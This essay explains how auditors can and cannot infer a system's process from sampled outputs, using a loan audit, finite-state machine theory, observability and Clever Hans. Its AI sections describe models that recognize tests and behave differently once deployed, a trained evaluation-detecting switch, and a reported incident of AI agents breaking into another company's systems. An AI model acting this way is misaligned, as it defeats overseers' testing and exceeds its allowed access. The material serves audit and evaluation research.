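# Verifying how a system works when only its outputs can be sampled

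## What it means to verify a process from its outputs

Auditors, regulators, engineers and examiners often have to judge how a system works when they can see only some of its outputs. An output claim is about particular results, such as "these 500 loan decisions were correct". A process claim is about how the system produces its results, such as "the lender makes its decisions without regard to the applicant's neighbourhood". Anyone with time and the right documents can settle the output claim by checking the 500 decisions. The process claim also covers every later decision, and people rely on it for those decisions.

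The gap between the two claims appears in very different systems. An AI model, whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules a programmer wrote, may answer every question in a test honestly and still shift its answers towards the opinions of users who state them. A company produces its accounts through bookkeeping, approvals and reconciliations, but the totals can be right even in a year when nobody did the reconciliations. An engine controller, the computer that manages a vehicle's fuel and exhaust treatment, can keep emissions under the limit in the laboratory and run the engine differently on the road, as Volkswagen's did. An examinee may write correct answers from knowledge or from a leaked copy of the exam, and the answers can look the same.

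American audit rules distinguish between correct accounts and effective controls. In auditing, a control is a procedure inside an organization meant to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Under *AS 2201*, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a material weakness in a company's controls may exist even when its financial statements contain no material misstatement. One material weakness is enough to stop the auditor from calling the controls effective, so a company can publish correct accounts and still fail the audit of its controls. The distinction matters because the same procedures will produce next year's accounts.

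Sterile medical products are an extreme case. In practice, nobody can show that a whole lot is sterile without destroying every article in it, so the articles that reach patients have not been tested for sterility. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore relies mainly on validating the sterilization process, with tests on samples as support.

### A lender and its claim

In this invented example, a lender takes applications for personal loans through a website. Each application gives the applicant's income, debts, employment, home address and the sum requested, and the lender's software returns "approve" or "decline". The lender says its decisions ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. An auditor may submit applications and see the decisions, but may not see the software, the lender's internal documents or the files of real customers.

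The lender needs an address to check identities and send out contracts, so the address field on the form doesn't show whether location affects decisions. Suppose the auditor submits 500 applications, compares each decision with the lender's published rules on income and debt, and finds no mistakes. This supports the output claim. But if the software uses the neighbourhood only where the published rules leave a case open, and none of the 500 was such a case, the process claim is false even though all 500 decisions are correct. Next year's borderline applicants would then be judged partly on where they live.

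"Ignore" is a loose word, so the auditor needs a version of the claim that evidence could count against. A workable version is that the neighbourhood plays no part in the decision. This implies that two applications that differ only in neighbourhood must receive the same decision. If the software contains no random element, a single pair with different decisions refutes the lender's claim. Pairs with matching decisions are weaker evidence, because there are formal limits on what an auditor can infer about a mechanism from its behaviour.

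### The black box

Electrical engineers faced the auditor's problem well before anyone audited lending software. W. Ross Ashby (1956) gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as "the Problem of the Black Box". An engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage he likes, and output terminals, from which he reads what he can to learn about the contents. In one real case, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Telephone engineers had a milder version of the problem because they tested circuits inside working machinery that they could not take apart without good reason. Ashby saw the same structure in a clinician who studies a brain-damaged patient through tests and speech, and in a child who learns which movement of a handle releases a door.

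The investigator works from what Ashby called a protocol, a record of the states of the inputs and outputs at successive moments. With a long enough record, the investigator can check whether the same input, applied in the same state, is always followed by the same result. If it is, the investigator can use a table of those transitions to predict what the box will do next. If it isn't, the investigator can include more variables, as a chemist does after finding that traces of chloride explain an erratic reaction, or settle for predicting averages. Ashby held that everything anyone can learn about the box from outside is a re-coding of the protocol.

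In output sampling, an auditor collects a finite record of a system's outputs, with or without choosing the inputs. Examples include reading 500 of the lender's old decision letters and sending in 500 applications to see the decisions.

Taking a sample can also change the thing sampled. Ashby's examples are a new type of enemy mine that explodes when investigated, and an animal that learns and that no simple manipulation can return to its untrained state. A psychologist studying the species can use a fresh animal, but an examiner testing a particular person has no substitute, and a question can surprise that person only once. AI models are much easier to test repeatedly, because an auditor can put the same query to an unchanged model thousands of times, each time in a new session. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, include this ease of repetition among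 the reasons why AI is well suited to testing from outside.

### What the auditor may see

An auditor's access level is what the auditor is allowed to examine. The table lists four levels for the lender, each with the nearest term from AI auditing, whose vocabulary comes from software testing.

| Access level | At the lender | Nearest term in AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Past decisions that the lender hands over | No settled term |
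| Outputs to chosen inputs | Decisions on applications the auditor writes | Black-box access |
| Records about the process | Design documents, change logs, the data used to build the software | Outside-the-box access |
| The internals themselves | The decision software, open to inspection | Grey-box access if partial, white-box access if full |

The AI terms follow Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. For a neural network, white-box access includes the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer), and the ability to train the model further. Sources differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, under grey-box access, while Charnock,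 Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include it in some forms of black-box access. If an audit report mentions only "black-box access", readers can't tell whether the auditor saw any of the model's reasoning.

Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, with each level including the ones before it, but access to records is separate. An auditor can have many documents and no way to query the system. Something close to this happened after autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query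 the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Most outsiders, by contrast, can do little more than query the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may see everything, while external researchers often rely on black-box interaction, though they also observe real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. Outsiders also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days of queries and a month of queries count as the same access level, though they can support very different conclusions.

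Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever the system is made of. They also hold that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong, because a system that recognizes the auditor's queries can treat them differently. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still reason in a biased way. For example, if applicants from one district have higher incomes on average, the lender's software could mark each of them down for their address and still approve the same share of applicants there as elsewhere.

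Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits and found that how much access to a model's interior helped depended on the claim being checked. One task tested a claim about outputs. The auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps, then trained a second network, the probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100 and how much of each classifier's interior the probe could see. With reasonably large probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

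Another task was closer to testing a claim about process. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to determine whether the reported response came from the query. A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation), no matter how many queries it was trained on. Scores rose when the probe had access to the raw number behind the prediction, and rose again when it had access to the network layers closest to the output and input.

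These were toy classifiers with five input features, and the probe judged one response at a time, so an auditor who compares many answers from the same model might do better than chance. Outputs were also informative in the third task, which was to spot lies told by large language models. Probes given only the reply text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. But on average, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one internal layer.

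### Three terms for error

Any audit method makes mistakes, and three terms help describe how they arise. The detection rate is the share of faulty systems that the audit finds. If 20 lenders secretly use the applicant's neighbourhood and the audit exposes 15 of them, the detection rate is 75 per cent. A false positive is a sound system that the audit flags as faulty, such as a lender that ignores addresses but fails because the auditor mistyped an income in one of two supposedly identical applications. The base rate is the share of audited systems that are faulty. If 20 of 200 audited lenders use the neighbourhood, the base rate is 10 per cent.

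The detection rate depends on both the method and the kind of fault it is looking for. The base rate depends on the population, so improving the method won't change it. In evaluations of AI models for dangerous abilities, a missed fault, or false negative, is an ability the evaluators fail to find, and a false positive is an ability they overestimate. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both, partly because evaluators with more time can re-run doubtful tests. The lender's auditor starts out knowing none of the three figures.

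### The objection that only outputs matter

An applicant who wants a fair decision may not care how the software reached it, and if the outputs are good, there may seem to be no reason to examine the process. The economist Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But it is only about performance, and experiments by Goyal and colleagues lend it some support for properties of the outputs, such as the fairness gap.

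In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, first printed in 1992, the philosopher Hausman (2012) identifies the error in Friedman's reasoning as the step from "a good theory is one that predicts well in its domain" to "the only test of a theory is whether its predictions in that domain come out right". Hausman compares the theory to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but nobody concludes from this that a mechanic's inspection of the engine is irrelevant. If a buyer could easily check the car's performance over its whole future, there would be no reason to open the hood. But a road test samples only a small part of that performance, and the mechanic's opinion helps the buyer judge the rest, especially when the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions or when it has broken down.

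So the objection holds if every future condition resembles the sample. Hausman grants that it has some force even when the resemblance is imperfect. A long record under steady conditions can replace much of an inspection, so a friend's old car that has run for seven years without trouble needs less inspection than a stranger's. Some internal faults also never affect anything the user cares about. A broken air-conditioner, for example, hardly matters in Alaska.

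The claim about outputs may itself be impossible to check directly, as the economist Simon (1963) argued against Friedman in *Problems of Methodology*. Simon said that nobody had tested by observation whether firms end up at the positions that maximize their profits, because an outside tester is no better able than the firm to work out where the maximum lies. Most of Friedman's critics had accepted his assumption that economists had done this. Refused loans present the same problem if a "correct" refusal means that the applicant would not have repaid. The loan was never made, so there is no repayment record, and confidence in the refusal has to come from what is known about how the lender decides.

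The lender's auditor can't easily establish that future applications resemble the sampled ones. They will differ in many ways, most of them harmless, and which differences matter depends on what the software takes into account, which is the point in dispute. If the lender opens in a second city, every address there will be new. The old sample is still a fair guide to the new decisions if the software ignores neighbourhoods, but it may be no guide at all if the software uses them. The auditor can't tell which is true from the 500 correct decisions, because they would look the same either way.

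## Deciding whether outputs can settle the claim

Whether seeing more than the first 500 decisions would settle the lender's claim depends on which kinds of software the auditor has to rule out. The mathematician Edward Moore made this question precise in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*.

### States and experiments

Moore studied finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input moves it to a next state by a fixed rule. Its current state is its only record of its past. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again. In Moore's version, the output depends only on the current state. An investigator experiments on a machine by feeding it a finite sequence of inputs and recording the outputs.

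Moore showed that even an investigator who has a machine's complete diagram cannot always determine which state it started in. His example has only four states.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

For any two of these states, some experiment can distinguish them. To distinguish A from B, the investigator sends a 0. From A the machine moves to D and shows 1, while from B it moves to A and shows 0. Sending a 1 distinguishes A from C in the same way. But no single experiment can identify the starting state among all four. If the first input is 0, a machine that started in A and one that started in C both reach D after identical outputs, so no later input can distinguish them. If the first input is 1, the same happens with A and B, which both lead to C.

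An investigator with two copies of the machine in the same starting state can solve the problem by sending 0 to one and 1 to the other. An auditor can do the same with two copies of an AI model, but not with a person taking an exam.

### A different machine with the same record

An auditor rarely has the diagram. For this case, Moore proved that any finite experiment on any machine would produce the same record on some other machines, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

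A simplified lending example shows why. Suppose every application in the test meets the lender's published rules, so sound software approves them all, and the auditor varies only the district, north or south. Software with a single state, "approve", does this. A rival version has four states. It counts northern applications in a row, shows "approve" at counts of zero, one and two, and moves to a "decline" state at the third. Any southern application returns the count to zero, so the software crudely caps lending in the north. Three northern applications in a row are its trigger condition, the circumstance in which a hidden part of the process changes the output.

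Now suppose the auditor submits 250 pairs of applications, each pair identical except that one is northern and one southern. Northern applications never come more than twice in a row, whatever the order within each pair, so the four-state software approves all 500. An auditor who submits three northern applications in a row will expose it, but a five-state version triggered by four in a row would pass that test too. Every finite test has a longest run of northern applications, and a version triggered only by a run one longer will pass it.

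*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that, under Moore's theorem, observations can establish a minimum number of states for a system but not a maximum. The rules inferred from the record may be all the rules of a small machine or some of the rules of a larger one. Researchers can still build a model on the observed states and test it further, but the record alone doesn't justify treating that model as complete.

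Fields also shows that the theorem is equivalent to the claim that no finite record can show that all its entries came from the same system. This is a practical worry for an auditor who queries a system over the internet, since the operator can replace the software between queries.

### Differences that no output reveals

The four-state software behaves differently from sound software in some circumstances, but other processes differ only internally. Two processes are observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs in every test the auditor can run. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a very small example. One machine has two states, both with output 0, and every input leaves it in its current state. Another has a single state with output 0. No experiment of any length distinguishes them. The paper also describes two ten-state machines. Neither can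 reproduce the other's transitions step by step, yet for every state of one there is a state of the other that gives the same outputs for ever.

Calude and colleagues prove that among all machines with a given behaviour there is a smallest one, unique apart from the names of its states. It results from merging all states that no input sequence can distinguish. Outputs can at best identify this smallest machine, so they cannot settle a process claim that depends on a distinction the merging removes. If the lender had said "our software never looks up the neighbourhood", the claim would be false for software that looks it up and discards it, yet the decisions would be the same. The auditor's version, that the neighbourhood plays no part in the decision, avoids this problem.

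Whether two systems are equivalent also depends on what the auditor can measure. In an example from Fields, a Geiger counter typically reads 3 counts per second both one metre from a certain cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity. An observer with only the counter can't tell the two sources apart, but one who can also measure the distance walked between readings might be able to.

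A process is identifiable if, even with unlimited observations of the available kind, it is the only process among those considered that fits them all. If two candidates are observationally equivalent, more observations cannot distinguish them. Because identifiability depends on which candidates are considered, an auditor who has good reason to rule some out can make the remaining ones identifiable.

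### What a limit on the number of states restores

If the auditor has good reason to believe that the lender's software has at most four states, a finite test can settle the simplified claim that it approves every application meeting the rules, whatever the district. The shortest route to a state never visits any state twice, so any state that a four-state machine can reach at all is reachable within three inputs. The auditor therefore submits all eight possible sequences of three applications from north and south, each meeting the rules, and resets the software before each sequence. If every output is "approve" and the software has at most four states, no sequence of these applications can reach a "decline" state.

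Each extra state the auditor allows for doubles the number of sequences, so there are 512 for ten states and 524,288 for twenty. With ten districts instead of two, each extra state multiplies the number by ten.

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 developed a general procedure called the W-method. It applies when the specification is a machine with several states, as communications protocol specifications often are. The tester prepares a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification and try every input in each state. The tester also prepares a second set, W, which contains at least one sequence that produces different outputs for any two states. Each test starts with a reset, runs a sequence from the first set, and finishes with a sequence from W. The final outputs show whether the system arrived in the right state. *Test selection based on finite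 state model* (1991) contrasts the W-method with methods that simplify testing by identifying the state from the response to a single sequence.

To allow for *k* extra states, the tester inserts every sequence of up to *k* inputs before the part from W. If the specification has *n* states and the system accepts *d* different inputs, the total test length grows in the worst case as *n*²(*n* + *k*)*d*^(*k*+1). For ten states and five inputs, the formula gives 5,000 inputs with no extra states, 27,500 with one and about 23 million with five.

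More efficient designs shorten the test for many machines, but in the worst case its length still includes the factor *d*^*k*. The extra states may form a combination lock, which changes the output only after one exact sequence of inputs, and a tester who doesn't know the combination has to try them all. The lender's four-state software is a lock of this kind, and its combination is north, north, north.

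The W-method needs a reset that works every time. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that a reset may need human intervention, which makes testing more expensive. Resets also cut a test into short pieces, and faults that involve extra states may show up only in a long unbroken run. Similarly, an auditor who opens a new session with an AI model for every question may miss faults that appear late in long sessions.

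Outputs give only a lower bound on the number of states, so the upper limit has to come from another source. Memory size gives a valid limit, but it is too large to be useful, since a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible configurations. Knowing the system's structure helps more. If design documents establish that the lender's software handles each application separately and keeps nothing afterwards, the order of applications cannot matter, which rules out the lock on northern runs. The software could still contain a lock that depends on a single application, such as a rule that applies only at one exact income.

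### How much of the state reaches the output

Engineers who control physical processes often know the rules a system follows but not its current state. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability for this situation. A system is observable if an engineer can compute its internal state from its inputs and outputs over time.

Linear systems have a simple test for observability. Write the state as a column *x* of *n* numbers. At each step a matrix *A* turns the present state into the next one, and a matrix *C* turns the state into the reading on the instruments. (Known inputs add terms that the engineer can subtract.) The first reading is *Cx*, the second *CAx*, the third *CA*²*x*, and so on. Stacking *C*, *CA*, up to *CA*^(*n*−1) gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, meaning *n* of its rows are linearly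 independent. Rows beyond *CA*^(*n*−1) never raise the rank, so if the first *n* readings don't determine the state, later ones won't either.

For example, an engine's exhaust system might have two chambers, with a temperature sensor in the first. Both temperatures are in degrees above the outside air. Each minute, the first chamber keeps 0.8 of its temperature and gains 0.1 of the second chamber's, while the second keeps 0.9 of its own. *C* is the row (1, 0), because the sensor measures only the first chamber, and *CA* is (0.8, 0.1). The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. If the sensor reads 50 and then 46, the first chamber accounts for 40 degrees of the second reading. The other 6 came from the second chamber, which must have been at 60 at the first reading.

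If perfect insulation separates the chambers, the 0.1 becomes 0. *CA* is then (0.8, 0), a multiple of *C*, so the rank falls to 1. The sensor reads 50, 40 and 32 whether the second chamber is at 60 degrees or 600.

The rank condition does not account for measurement error. In the system that passed, the engineer multiplies the unexplained part of the reading by ten, so a half-degree error in the second reading becomes a five-degree error in the answer. If the second chamber passed on only 0.001 of its temperature, the same half-degree error would become 500 degrees. The system would still pass Kalman's test, but no real sensor would be accurate enough.

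An auditor seldom needs the whole state. Later work on functional observability examines whether the outputs determine one particular quantity, which they can do even in a system that fails the full test. For example, an auditor can still check a claim about the first chamber after someone installs the insulation. But all these tests require *A* and *C*, which the engineer takes from the design or from physics. From the readings alone, nobody could tell the insulated exhaust from one with no second chamber.

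### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the theory that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a questioner types. He imagined programmers who write down every possible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour, in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the questioner types a remark, a machine searches this list for a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the reply that comes next. The machine would give sensible replies to any questioner for the full hour, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

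One reply is that nobody could build the table. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 10^90 ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking an account of what intelligence is, and such an account fails if it is wrong about any possible case.

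This is a fair answer in philosophy, but an auditor has to choose among processes that could exist. Physics limits how much a system can store, much as a design document might limit its number of states. A long conversation on subjects the auditor chooses is therefore good evidence that the system isn't reciting a complete table, though it doesn't show what the system is doing instead.

The size argument weakens as the range of questions narrows. If an exam draws 40 questions from a bank of 400, a table of 400 answers covers every possible exam, and a candidate with a leaked copy can memorize it. A fixed, public set of test questions for AI models has the same weakness. The size argument also doesn't rule out a system that stores the answers to common questions and works out the rest.

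### Systems that can recognize the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing language models as an identifiability problem. The claim being tested is that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every possible interaction, not only in tests. Each hypothesis about the model specifies how it would respond in every such interaction. The response may also depend on a signal *z*, anything the model can observe that correlates with a test, such as the standard layout of benchmark questions. Behaviour that depends on such signals is called test recognition or, in the literature on AI models, evaluation awareness.

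The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on *z*.
- Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and diverge elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the evaluator can't tell the two hypotheses apart from behaviour alone. Each response in every tested interaction has the same probability under both hypotheses, whatever value *z* takes during the test. Every possible set of test results therefore also has the same probability under both, so no rule for interpreting the results can do better than guessing.

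Assuming that two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks nearly assumes the conclusion that outputs cannot distinguish them. As with Moore's machines, such pairs are easy to find when testing is finite, unless something restricts the hypotheses. Test recognition matters because it can make further testing of the same kind useless. A broader test can eventually include a trigger such as three northern applications in a row. But if the hidden behaviour appears only when there is no sign of a test, every additional test question carries a sign that prevents it.

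Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, only half the layouts have them. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. Under deployment conditions, they failed 0.024 and 48.4 per cent of the time, respectively.

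The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use. The limit depends on how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in. This is measured by *I*, the mutual information, in nats, between the observations and the setting, with test and use equally likely beforehand. The probability of any response, or group of responses, can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). If the observations reveal nothing, *I* is zero and the behaviour is the same. At *I* = 0.02 the limit is 0.2, so a response that never occurs in tests could still make up a fifth of the responses in use. Lowering that to one in a hundred requires an *I* of 0.00005. If the model can always tell which setting it is in, *I* is about 0.69 and the limit exceeds 1, so behaviour in use could differ completely from behaviour in tests.

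An auditor can therefore learn more by making tests resemble ordinary use, but the resemblance has to be very close to rule out rare misbehaviour. Auditors have to measure how well actual models recognize tests.

To show that a model can behave differently under evaluation, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. On new questions, it chose the right label every time. When the announcements were paraphrased, it chose correctly in only 15.9 per cent of cases and gave neither label in two thirds. It had evidently learned to react to particular wording more than to the idea of an evaluation.

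Some researchers hope that training favours simple behaviour and so eliminates hidden switches. Santos-Grueiro counters that producing this switch took only about 1,500 training examples. But those examples were designed to produce it, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce a hidden switch.

Santos-Grueiro says testing is still useful despite the theorem, because tests can find failures and measure performance within the range they cover. Santos-Grueiro also says that the theorem doesn't make good behaviour evidence of deception, and that outputs may identify the policy if the possible policies are simple enough, for instance linear.

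In the lender's case, such a restriction could come from design documents establishing that the software adds up weighted fields to give a score, and that one field is a numerical index of the neighbourhood. If the auditor can see the score, a single pair of applications that differ only in the index reveals its weight. If the two scores are equal, the weight is zero for every application, past or future. If the auditor sees only "approve" or "decline", the pair is informative only when it lies close to the approval threshold. Without the design documents, equal scores would show only that the index made no difference for that pair.

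### Limits of computation

Even with full access to the code or weights, an auditor may be unable to calculate, without sampling, whether any input breaks the claim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects worst-case results on this problem. For sufficiently expressive programs, verifying any non-trivial property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

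Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for neural networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 30 units can have up to 2^30 on-off patterns, about a billion. No known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. For one idealized kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed can grow exponentially.

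Two of the results that Großmann cites concern AI safety more directly. The first is that deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass in one direction only, and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. The second is about monitoring a system during use. Whether an action will cause harm is also undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems.

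Finding an input that breaks a claim about a network may take an enormous search, but running the network once on that input is enough to confirm that it does. In general, there is no known way to prove that no such input exists with a proof that is short and quick to check.

As Großmann acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and restricted systems and properties may be much easier to check. They count against a procedure that could certify any system, but an auditor needs to check only one claim about one system, which may not be a hard case. If the lender's software is a scorecard with a dozen weights, anyone allowed to see it can check the neighbourhood's weight in a minute.

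### What to write down before testing

Every conclusion from outputs to process rests on assumptions about what the system could be. If the auditor writes them down before testing, readers can dispute them, and the auditor can't adjust them later to suit the results. The lender's auditor needs at least these:

| Assumption | At the lender | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs can show the difference that the claim is about | The claim is that the neighbourhood plays no part in decisions, not that the software never reads it | No amount of testing bears on the claim |
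| Earlier inputs don't affect later outputs | The software handles each application separately | A run of applications can trigger a change that pairs never reach |
| One system gives all the outputs | The version under test is the one that serves customers | The record may describe software that no customer meets |
| There is no random element | The same application always gets the same decision | Two decisions in a pair may differ by chance |
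| The system can't recognize the test | The auditor's applications look like those of ordinary customers | Matching pairs describe behaviour under test only |
| Any fault affects more than a few rare inputs | If the software uses the neighbourhood, it does so for a sizeable share of borderline applications | The test can easily miss the fault |

The auditor can partly test some of these assumptions from outside. Submitting the same application several times may reveal a random element, and submitting a run of northern applications may reveal that earlier applications affect later decisions. Matching results don't prove either assumption, for the reasons Moore gave. To confirm that the tested version is the one in use, the auditor needs change logs or a binding statement from the lender. If the auditor can't find support for an assumption, they should narrow the claim, for example to applications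 submitted one at a time to the version in use in March.

The auditor has to put a number on the assumption about rare inputs by stating how rare a fault the test is meant to find. Finding a fault that affects one borderline application in ten takes a far smaller sample than finding one that affects one in ten thousand.

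## Choosing inputs that separate rival explanations

The lender's auditor could learn little about neighbourhoods from the 500 correct decisions. For a more informative test, the auditor lists the rival explanations for the outputs, works out what each predicts for various inputs, and looks for an input on which the predictions differ. If each prediction for that input is definite, any result contradicts at least one explanation. If the explanations make the same predictions for every input, they are observationally equivalent, and the auditor needs another kind of evidence.

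### Paired applications

Suppose one explanation is that the software follows only the published rules, and the other is that it also marks down applicants from the north. The two explanations predict different decisions only for northern applications close to the approval threshold, so the auditor writes a borderline application and submits it twice, once with a southern address and once with a northern one.

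The auditor can find the borderline by varying the sum requested. If larger requests never improve an applicant's chances, eight applications are enough to find the largest loan the software approves between 0 and 20,000, to within 100. The auditor then repeats the search with the other address. A limit of 11,400 in the south and 10,900 in the north would refute the lender's claim and show that the northern address lowers the limit by about 500.

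Past decisions are a poor substitute for paired applications. If most northern applicants work at the docks and few southerners do, a higher refusal rate for northerners could be due to their address or their employer. The records can't separate the two because they nearly always occur together. Paired applications break that link, but only for the field the auditor changes. The table gives four rules the software might apply to borderline applications.

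| Rule | South, office job | North, office job | South, docks | North, docks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores address and employer | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Declines northern addresses | Approve | Decline | Approve | Decline |
| Declines dock workers | Approve | Approve | Decline | Decline |
| Declines dock workers from the north | Approve | Approve | Approve | Decline |

An auditor who takes an office worker's application and changes only the address sees the first two columns of decisions. This comparison exposes only the rule against northern addresses. It misses the rule against northern dock workers, which also breaks the lender's claim and would apply to most of the north's real applicants. Submitting all four combinations of address and occupation distinguishes all four rules. Each additional yes-or-no field doubles the number of combinations, so ten fields need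 1,024, and the auditor soon has to decide which combinations are suspicious enough to test.

The rule against all dock workers satisfies the auditor's wording, because two dock workers get the same decision wherever they live, but it mainly affects people in the north. The lender may have included the employer because dock work is irregular, or as a stand-in for the address. The auditor can't determine which from any set of applications, and so should report the rule and leave the motive to other evidence.

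### Clever Hans

In 1904 many people in Berlin believed that a horse called Hans could read, count and do sums. He answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him for years and also let other people question him. Hans might have known the answers, or he might have picked them up from the people around him. Because the questioner normally knew the answer, both explanations predicted correct taps.

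In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether a horse could read numbers and add, or was responding to cues from people who knew the answers. He used questions whose answers nobody present knew. When Hans was shown number cards that no person could see, he tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 tests, against 98 per cent of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. The experimenters repeated each test immediately, this time knowing the answer, and Hans got 29 out of 31 right. Because the repeats were immediate, tiredness or a run of hard sums would have affected both sets of results.

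Hans evidently depended on the questioner, but these tests couldn't show how. Von Osten thought the horse heard questions that people asked only in their minds. He ran his own experiment, and the results fit his theory. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, and when he left it a path to the horse's ear, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the experiment and got correct answers with the sound blocked, even when he hadn't asked the question in his mind at all. Von Osten knew what his theory predicted in each test, and Hans was responding to von Osten, so the experiment was very unlikely to contradict the theory even if it was false.

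Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in his view or out of it. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and 6 per cent of the 35 in which he did not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference. In another 11 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner.

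Those uncertain cases mattered more in an earlier series with smaller blinders. In 39 of its 108 tests, it was unclear whether Hans could see, and he answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone, and a careless reader would have concluded that sight didn't matter.

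The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. They are stronger evidence than the failures alone because a horse can fail for many reasons, but few explanations predict which wrong answer he will give.

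Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6 per cent as the success rate when von Osten did not know the answer, but in Pfungst's book that is the rate when the horse could not see the questioner.

### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

An auditor who arrives after the event can't choose the inputs, but the rival explanations may still predict different things about a part of the record that nobody has examined. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used this approach to look for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000. A large rise in a class's scores could come from good teaching or from someone altering the answer sheets.

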